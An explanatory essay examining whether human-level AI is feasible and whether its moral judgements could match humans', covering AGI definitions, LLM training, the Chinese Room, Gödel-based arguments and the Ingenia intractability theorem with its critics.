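# Whether human-level AI is feasible, and whether its moral judgements could match those of humans

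## The two claims and what they mean

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means an AI system that matches human abilities across the range of cognitive tasks, including reasoning, learning, remembering, using language and dealing with other people. Researchers and companies mostly call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could replace a human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Several AI companies now say they aim to build AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is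 here. Experts disagree*.

Sceptics often make two claims. One is that there is no current evidence of human-level AI. The other is that such a system, even if somebody built it, would not make moral judgements the way humans do. Many people hold each claim, for different reasons, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

### The claim about evidence

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus respond to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that "we see no evidence that the original standards have been met." They object that other people have used scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as a substitute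 for that competence.

Two Australian researchers reached a similar conclusion about Astra for different reasons. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be surprised if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, thinks nobody has a definition or a measure stable enough to decide the matter. If a long search found no such trivial task that Astra fails, that would count against Walsh's view but would not affect Johnson's objection.

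"Evidence of human-level AI" can mean evidence that such a system exists today, or evidence that people could build one. The views of Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, illustrate the difference. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Goertzel and other pioneers always expected machines to surpass people one day. Goertzel has also used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark. These views are consistent. If human-level AI were impossible, no present system could have reached it, but the absence of such a system today would not show that one is impossible. Nobody had flown an aeroplane in 1900, even though aeroplanes were possible.

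### The claim about moral judgement

The other claim is about what human-level AI would lack if it existed, so the arrival of such AI would not refute it. Someone could accept everything Chen and colleagues say and still hold this claim. Their own comment is compatible with this. A reader's critique at *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them comparing today's systems to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when asked, and reports their view that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. On that view, a system could be generally intelligent without being morally responsible for anything.

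The opposite combination is just as coherent. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's magazine, that he does not think current AI has moral competence, but that "future AI systems might".

People who measure machine ability also treat the two questions separately. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten mental faculties, among them memory, reasoning and social cognition. They place a system's alignment with human values outside the ten, among its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. A perfect score on all ten would therefore not show whether a system's moral judgements match those of humans.

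Judging right and wrong is arguably one of the cognitive tasks that people perform. If so, a machine that could not do it would by definition fall short of human level, and the sceptic's claim would come close to contradicting itself. The distinction between ability and tendency at least partly resolves this difficulty. A historian may predict very well what a Victorian magistrate would have condemned, without condemning any of it. Similarly, a machine might be able to produce human moral verdicts on request but favour others when left to itself, or it might produce them without judging anything. How much the claim asserts depends on what "human in its moral judgements" means.

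### Three definitions of human-level AI

The claim about evidence depends just as much on a definition. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most abstract of the main candidates, defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment responds to its actions with observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. In one example, a player repeatedly guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

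Legg and Hutter then add up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ. Simple environments thus carry more weight than complicated ones. No general procedure can calculate K, so nobody can work out the score exactly. The scale is also absolute. An IQ places a person within a population, and Legg and Hutter avoided that on purpose, because machines may differ from each other by many orders of magnitude. As a result, no point on their scale bears the label "human".

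OpenAI's Charter gives an economic definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a threshold, and labour markets provide some of the evidence for whether it has been met. Johnson objects that the definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation. Johnson also objects that it ranks productivity above ethical judgement and care.

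A third approach compares the machine with an individual person, in breadth (how many kinds of task it can do) and depth (how well it does each). Both matter, because a pocket calculator has superhuman depth but almost no breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, weights them equally, and reserves the name AGI for a score of 100%. Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the share of those people the machine beats on each faculty. Chen and colleagues also compare machines with individuals. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they argue that no person knows everything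 or masters every task, so it is unfair to require this of a machine.

These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a company builds an office system that keeps accounts, drafts contracts, writes software and answers customers without supervision, and does so better than the people who now do these jobs. Suppose too that such jobs make up most of the economically valuable work. The system forgets every midnight whatever it learnt that day, so its owners have divided the work into tasks it can finish before then. It is AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by that of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it scores zero on long-term memory storage, one of their ten abilities, and so its total cannot exceed 90%. They discuss a nearly identical case and describe such a system as impaired by a form of "amnesia". The system would earn some score on Legg and Hutter's scale, though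 a poor one wherever success takes more than a day's learning, and that scale has no pass mark.

Conversely, a machine that exactly matched one accomplished, well-educated person could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but fail OpenAI's, because no single person outperforms the rest of humanity at most kinds of paid work.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied a similar test to real systems. It examined the argument that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported that conclusion. Under the economic family, the question could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour, and under the other three the systems were not AGI. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and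 2025, so the individual results are tentative and already old. The finding that the answer depends on the definition is more reliable, and the imagined office system shows the same thing without any scoring. The claim that there is no evidence of human-level AI is therefore incomplete without a definition.

### How developers train a large language model

Most of the systems in this dispute are large language models (LLMs) or are built around one. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers collect a vast amount of text and split it into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. The network takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the piece that did come next, then adjusts the numbers to make that piece slightly more probable.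 It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. The same reasoning applies to morals. Human writing is full of promises, betrayals, excuses and blame, and a network that predicts how such passages continue must pick up regularities in how people judge these things.

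At this point the model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with a list of further questions. Developers therefore train it again, a step called fine-tuning. They typically start with sample answers written by people. Then they ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second network to predict those choices, and adjust the LLM until the second network scores its answers highly. In mathematics and programming, where software can check a result, they can reward correct answers directly. Developers increasingly seek improvements in ability from this later stage of training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment.

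An LLM's moral answers therefore have two human sources, the writing it learnt to predict and the ratings that shaped its replies. This training should produce some resemblance to human verdicts, whatever else happens inside the model. Ratings also reward whatever raters like to read. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 LLMs of various sizes overwhelmingly justified their moral choices in the language of the highest stages of a psychological scale of moral development, close to the reverse of the human pattern. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds, but they present this as an inference from a correlation and did not show that fine-tuning was the cause.

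### Verdicts, grounds and the act of judging

A woman has promised to help a friend move house at noon. On the way she finds a stranger who has fallen and hurt his leg. She waits with him for the ambulance and reaches her friend two hours late. Ruth and Tom both think she acted acceptably. Ruth compares the harms and thinks an injured man alone on a pavement stood to suffer more than a friend with boxes to carry. Tom instead thinks that everyone understands a promise like this to have an exception for emergencies, and that the friend would have released her from it if asked.

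Ruth and Tom agree in their verdict (the moral answer they give) but differ in their grounds (the considerations they offer for it). Because of this difference, a small change to the story could make them disagree. If the friend had warned the woman who made the promise that he needed her at noon whatever happened, and she had agreed, Tom's exception would no longer apply and he would think she did wrong. Ruth's comparison of harms would not change, so neither would her verdict. Two people can also share grounds but reach opposite verdicts, even when both weigh the injury against the promise.

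A similar pattern has already appeared between people and machines, though on a non-moral question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which LLMs and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final classifications often matched, but they used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models classified confidently.

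Most research on machine morality has looked at models' verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests for this focus and for using scenarios where the morally important features have already been picked out. They propose scoring how well a model finds those features itself, how it weighs them, what moral reasons it attaches to them, whether it reaches a coherent judgement, and whether it notices missing information.

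Haas and colleagues, in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May, one of the co-authors, gives an example in UAB Reporter. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent judge's verdict should therefore depend on the party but not on the day. Moral competence requires more than Ruth and Tom have shown so far, because the considerations must produce the verdict. A model could recite Ruth's reason after reaching "acceptable" in some other way, and Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling this apart from moral competence the facsimile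 problem.

It is a further question whether the machine is judging at all. A vast card index could contain, word for word, the verdict and reason Ruth would give for this story and every variation on it. Its verdicts and reasons would match hers perfectly, yet hardly anyone would say that the card index judges the woman. The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses a device of this kind, a look-up table, in a comment at Daily Nous to challenge the idea that the right outputs are enough for intelligence.

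People disagree about what moral competence requires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of the term that requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. By that standard, current LLMs have no moral competence. Haas and colleagues' definition does not mention concern for others, so a future machine could conceivably meet their standard and fail the stronger one. Two researchers who both deny that a model has "moral competence" may therefore be denying different things.

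If the sceptic's claim is about verdicts, it is a prediction that experiments could overturn, although people disagree, so the machine has a range of answers to match. A claim about the grounds for those verdicts is harder to test, because it requires sets of altered cases like the one that distinguished Ruth from Tom. If the claim is that the machine would not really be judging, no number of matching answers can refute it, and its defenders have to argue for it from an account of what moral judgement is.

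## Whether a physical machine could do what a brain does

If no machine could ever do what a brain does, the sceptics' claim about evidence would always hold. The mathematician Alan Turing, who helped found the theory of computing in the 1930s, gave the question its best-known form. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game.

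In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Typing hides voices and faces, but the questions can be about anything, from sonnets to chess. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. He accepted that a machine might lose because it thinks differently from a human, so failing the test would not prove that it cannot think.

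He expected a digital computer to be enough because it can imitate any other machine that works in steps, given sufficient memory and time and the right instructions. Such a computer moves from one definite state to another, following instructions held in its memory. Each new mental ability would therefore require only a new program, rather than a new kind of machine.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he spent much of the paper on objections. One objection was that no machine would ever do certain things, such as enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or tell right from wrong. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were clumsy and had a single purpose. He replied to several of the examples individually, but not to the one about right and wrong.

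Another objection was that the nervous system works continuously rather than in steps. A small error in the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what follows, so a digital computer could not reproduce the system's behaviour exactly. Turing compared the brain with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that also works continuously. An analyser computing π might usually give 3.14 but sometimes 3.13 or 3.15. A digital computer could not predict which answer the analyser would give, but it could choose among the same answers with the same probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

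### The simulation argument

Later writers built a more general argument on physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, who think human-level AI is mathematically impossible, set it out in three steps before attacking it:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

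If all three are true, nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain. In quantum mechanics, the second step has an exact form. The state of a closed system after time t is its starting state multiplied by

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of the system's parts and the forces between them. Anyone who knew H and the starting state could in principle calculate every later state. A brain is not closed, since it exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so the calculation would have to include those too.

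The third step is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing each proposed a limit on what anyone could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned this into the claim that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs of the computer and the system could tell them apart, even statistically. An ordinary computer can only approximate the systems of classical physics, because their states vary continuously. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, with this kind of computer, the principle is compatible with quantum theory.

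In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be human-level AI. The emulation need not be perfect. It only has to simulate the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries, and he allows for "defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build it. He supports the first premise with biology, in which every organ appears to consist of parts that obey laws. He says the most likely reason for denying this premise would be a belief that something non-physical, which no machine could imitate, affects what the brain does. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

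His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised the difficulty that only intelligent creatures can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they would find that it had evolved in their own past even if this were extraordinarily rare. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers noted that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, which suggests that it is not so rare, but he agreed to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

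Neither argument is evidence that human-level AI exists today, but the emulation argument also applies to moral judgement. For example, Ruth excused a woman for breaking a promise in order to help an injured stranger. A good enough emulation of Ruth would excuse the woman too, give the same reason, and respond as Ruth does when the details of the story change. If such an emulation is possible, then a machine could match a human in both its moral judgements and its reasons for them.

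### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

Landgrebe and Smith think the mind is physical. Their first objection is that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and that modern physics supplies good models mostly of artificial or highly idealised situations. Deutsch also treats the principle as open to revision. He compares it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute but which physicists would give up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. The simulation argument is therefore not a proof, but the objection does not identify anything that would prevent a machine from matching human abilities. A machine could match them even if the principle were not true of everything in nature, as long as a computer could approximate the processes that matter for intelligent behaviour.

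Landgrebe and Smith also object that nobody could obtain H and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings, which the calculation requires. This objection looks decisive against a plan to copy one particular brain particle by particle, but it is much weaker against a plan to build something with the same abilities. Two people who can both do long division have brains that differ in nearly every detail, so the ability cannot depend on one exact arrangement of particles. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, such as LLMs, which produce mostly correct syntax, but they deny that any model could capture the total behaviour of the brain. That denial rests on a separate mathematical argument about complex systems, and the number of particles does not establish it.

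Nobody knows how much detail an emulation could leave out. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, raised this problem over a simulation by IBM researchers that news reports compared to a cat's brain. The researchers treated the neuron as the basic unit and ignored nearly everything smaller, without showing that the smaller details were irrelevant. Errors at that level might cancel out, or they might add up to very different behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith point out that psychoactive drugs impair thought even though they disturb only part of the system. But people still reason well after drinking coffee, so the brain evidently tolerates some disturbances and not others. Researchers would need experiments to find out which simplifications are safe. Chalmers guessed, without presenting his estimates as science, that researchers would simulate individual cells and their connections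 very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure and one more for the body and its environment.

The last of the three objections is that even a perfect copy would follow only one history. Landgrebe and Smith regard human thought as non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history may differ from the average over many parallel ones, or may not exist. A single simulated history would therefore not provide a model that predicts an open, changing environment. This may well be true, but Ruth is not such a model either. She has lived one life and cannot forecast the stock market, yet she copes with strangers and missed appointments. If a copy of her brain, in a suitable body, began to diverge from her on the first morning, it would predict her actions next year poorly, but it could still be about as capable as she is, which is all that human-level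 AI requires. Turing's digital computer likewise gave the right sort of answer about π without predicting the analyser's next answer.

### Whether a machine could learn the abilities

An engineer who does not copy a brain has to find some other way to its abilities. Defenders of neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function f, a closed and bounded set of inputs, and a margin of error ε, however small. There is then a network of the form

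g(x) = C · σ(A·x + b)

whose output is within ε of f(x) for every input x in the set. A, b and C contain the network's adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed continuous curve that can have any shape except that of a polynomial. For a simple graph, it is easy to see why this works. If σ is S-shaped, one unit of the network can produce a step up and another a step down, which together make a bump. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights, placed side by side, will trace any continuous curve.

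So if intelligent behaviour is a function of this kind, some network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but list three gaps. The theorem does not show that training on a limited number of examples would find the right numbers. It applies to a fixed range of inputs, while people keep meeting new kinds of situation. It also assumes that the function is stable, which they think is not true of human behaviour.

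The gap about training is the most serious in practice. Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The program followed a short rule, but examples would not reveal it. The only way to find out whether training finds useful functions is to try it. The limit on inputs seems less important for a machine that converses by text, because there are only finitely many conversations of any given length. In principle a card index could cover them all, but nobody could ever fill in the cards, which also shows how little the theorem guarantees.

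Its successes have weakened an older objection. In 1972, when much AI research consisted of writing rules for manipulating symbols, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. An experienced driver, he argued, responds to a situation without consulting rules and could not write down everything she knows. Any list of rules would also need further rules about when to apply them. Turing had already considered a similar argument, using the example of a traffic light that shows red and green at once. He agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality, but replied that people could still be machines, because laws of nature may govern what they do even where no rule guides them.

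As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, perhaps as a network of simple connected units. Dreyfus's argument is therefore strongest against programmers who try to write a skill down. Turing had already suggested avoiding this problem by building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. He expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

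In 2012, Google researchers showed a network 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube, and it learnt to detect cats without being given a rule for recognising one. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, describes both this result and a later one, in which researchers made a network misclassify pictures by altering them in ways that people could not see. The network had acquired a skill that nobody had formalised, though apparently not quite the human skill. Bishop also recalls what Dreyfus called the "first step fallacy": a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer the moon, but climbing trees will never take it there. This remains a fair warning about extrapolating from early successes. But we can no longer infer that no machine can have a skill, moral or otherwise, because people cannot state the rules for it.

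### Behaviour without a mind

Some critics accept that a machine might behave exactly as a person does, but deny that behaving this way would amount to understanding. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but an English rulebook tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies them purely by shape. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and his replies answers. With practice and a good enough rulebook, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks.

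According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know that a Chinese story was about hamburgers. Defenders can say that a second system inside the man understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle thinks this begs the question, but his own answer assumes that nothing inside the man can understand what he does not, which is the point in dispute.

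The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are causally connected to the things they stand for. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of his replies move the limbs, but he does not know this and still sees only shapes. He answers the proposal to simulate a Chinese speaker's neurons in the same way, by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes. If he is right, even a successful brain emulation might understand nothing. Chalmers disagrees, but he measures intelligence by behaviour alone in his argument, so the argument does not depend on who is right.

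The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had made a version of this objection in a lecture, saying he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can observe another person's feelings either, and that people avoid endless argument by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Searle responds that he is asking what people have when they understand, not how anyone else knows that they do. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He also holds that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think, perhaps even one with a different chemistry.

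If human level is a matter of ability, the Chinese Room does not support the claim that there is no evidence of human-level AI, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. But it bears directly on the claim about moral judgement. If the man in the room were given the story of the broken promise in Chinese, he could give Ruth's verdict and her reason without knowing that anyone was hurt. If Searle is right about understanding, the man has not judged the woman, just as a card index of Ruth's answers would not have judged her.

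In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) extends the objection to machine learning and also uses it against the claim about ability. He criticises Chen and colleagues for counting a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. He argues that a mere simulation could meet that definition, just as fool's gold would meet a definition of gold as "a yellow metal". He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. A computer, in his view, responds only to the physical properties of symbols. Because those properties usually correspond to meanings, it can produce humanlike text, and more training makes the text more convincing. He compares this to stage magic, which could never become real magic however good the tricks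 were, because its methods are of the wrong kind.

On this view, benchmark scores are no evidence of intelligence at all, and nothing a machine does could count against the view. A commenter on Feser's post asked whether there is any specific behaviour that computers will never manage, and the post does not name one. The consequence for moral judgement resembles Searle's. A machine without concepts has no concept of wrongness, so it could print the right verdict but could not judge whether an act is wrong.

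The comparison with magic needs more support than Feser's post gives it. Neurons also respond to the physical and chemical properties of signals. If that does not prevent a brain from grasping meanings, Feser needs a further reason to think it prevents a computer from doing so. Some simulations also do what the thing they simulate does. A contributor to the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. Feser's argument requires that thinking be more like the hurricane, so that a simulation of thinking would not actually think.

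The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds a view of that kind about consciousness, but not about intelligence. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defines biological naturalism as the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, while a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. Brains also depend on continuous electrical fields, precise timing and freely spreading chemicals, which a digital computer can generally only approximate, and some biological functions, such as metabolism, require particular materials. He does not rule out conscious machines, and thinks they become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most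 of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine might have them without being alive.

Biological naturalism allows for a human-level AI that is not conscious. But Seth adds that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If it is necessary for any form that people have, an unconscious machine could not fully match human intelligence. If moral judgement requires feelings such as sympathy or guilt, and Seth's biological naturalism is right, a conventional computer could agree with Ruth about every case without ever making a moral judgement. An artificial system more like a living thing might be able to make one.

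## Mathematical arguments that human-level AI is impossible

Even if the mind is wholly physical, human-level AI could be impossible to build for two reasons. There might be some human ability that no computer program could have, or a suitable program might exist but be impossible to find. The oldest mathematical argument for impossibility uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem and is meant to show the stronger conclusion, that no such program exists. Two recent arguments concern the search for the program. If any of these arguments succeeded, no future system could overturn the sceptics' claim about evidence.

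### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated exactly enough that a computer can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with enough basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement about whole numbers.

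He showed how to write, for any such system F, an arithmetical statement G that is true if and only if F contains no proof of G. Suppose F did contain a proof of G. Checking a proof is a routine calculation that F has enough arithmetic to carry out, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

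The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to minds in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a machine could prove exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician could prove.
2. The machine follows a program, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G.
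4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has a Gödel statement of its own. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that Penrose accepts that thought may be some kind of computation, but not one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could carry out. Penrose expects undiscovered physics to explain how brains carry out such a computation. He therefore has to reject the principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

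The standard reply is that the mathematician may not be able to see that G is true. Gödel showed only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if F captures everything she can prove, she cannot prove that F is consistent, and she has no advantage over the machine.

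A mathematician might still feel sure that her own reasoning is consistent. But the logician Gottlob Frege felt sure of the axioms on which he meant to base arithmetic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that they led to a contradiction. Lucas answered such worries by pointing out that an inconsistent system of ordinary logic proves every statement, including 2 + 2 = 5, while people who find a contradiction give something up. But a programmer could also write a machine that asserts statements provisionally and withdraws them when they conflict. Turing had already replied to the objection from Gödel's theorem in 1950, saying that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits and that people often give wrong answers themselves.

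Suppose, though, that Ruth is a flawless mathematician and knows it. Someone hands her a billion-line program that happens to describe her mathematical reasoning exactly. To see that the program's Gödel statement is true, she would have to know that the program is consistent. She can infer this from her own flawlessness only if she knows that the program describes her reasoning. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that people may be machines of this kind as long as they cannot find out which ones. The theorem therefore limits what a machine could know about itself, and perhaps what a person could, but it does not show that people are not machines.

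### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities exists in principle. They argue that nobody could find one by learning from human behaviour, because the problem is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10^30, more than a computer running at a billion steps a second could have completed since the Big Bang.

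Their theorem takes its name from an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples of human behaviour from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Her problem, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

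Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of a situation's description in bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is one of these, and A has to beat that chance by a margin ε(n). Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, but for large n they must stay above 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

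For example, suppose the situations are short stories and the behaviours are Ruth's verdicts, "acceptable" or "wrong". Random guesses would match her verdicts half the time. Dr. Ingenia succeeds if she has a reasonable chance of producing a program that matches them slightly more often than that. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose this low standard. They reason that if even this task is intractable, building a human-level system from messy real data must be harder still.

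The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and has a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x every time, or no program that short has a success rate above

1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n this is barely distinguishable from a coin toss. The solver has to say which is the case. That sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable. Results of this sort depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no quick method of solution. Most experts believed this when Guerzhoy wrote in 2026, but nobody had proved it.

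If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, the solver could feed it pairs from the puzzle, treating x as a situation and y as a behaviour, and setting K equal to k. The method would return a program, which the solver would test on fresh pairs. The solver would repeat this many times and keep the best program. That program will very probably beat chance if a perfect program exists, and will not if no short program can beat chance. The solver could therefore settle Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast method cannot exist.

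Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however human it seems. They say the same of systems limited to one broad human ability, such as language or reasoning. They also rule out assembling a mind from separately learnt parts, because if that were tractable, learning the whole would be too.

### What the proof leaves out

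In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) traces the error to the symbol D. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In their proof, Dr. Ingenia's method also has to work on the pairs from any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, so D can be any distribution that an efficient procedure can sample. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on those pairs, so the solver could not use it. The proof rules out only a fast method that learns every efficiently computable pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that there are patterns no fast method can learn.

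If Ruth condemns the behaviour in 60% of the stories, a program that always prints "wrong" agrees with her 60% of the time. The program has no ability to judge behaviour, but it meets the standard that is supposed to be unattainable.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would lead to false conclusions. The mathematics doesn't rely on anything specific to people, so one can replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. Neural networks learnt to do this in 2012. One could also "prove" that no machine can learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type can be hard. Some of those puzzles have a special structure that makes them easy, and nobody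 knows whether human behaviour has a structure that makes it learnable.

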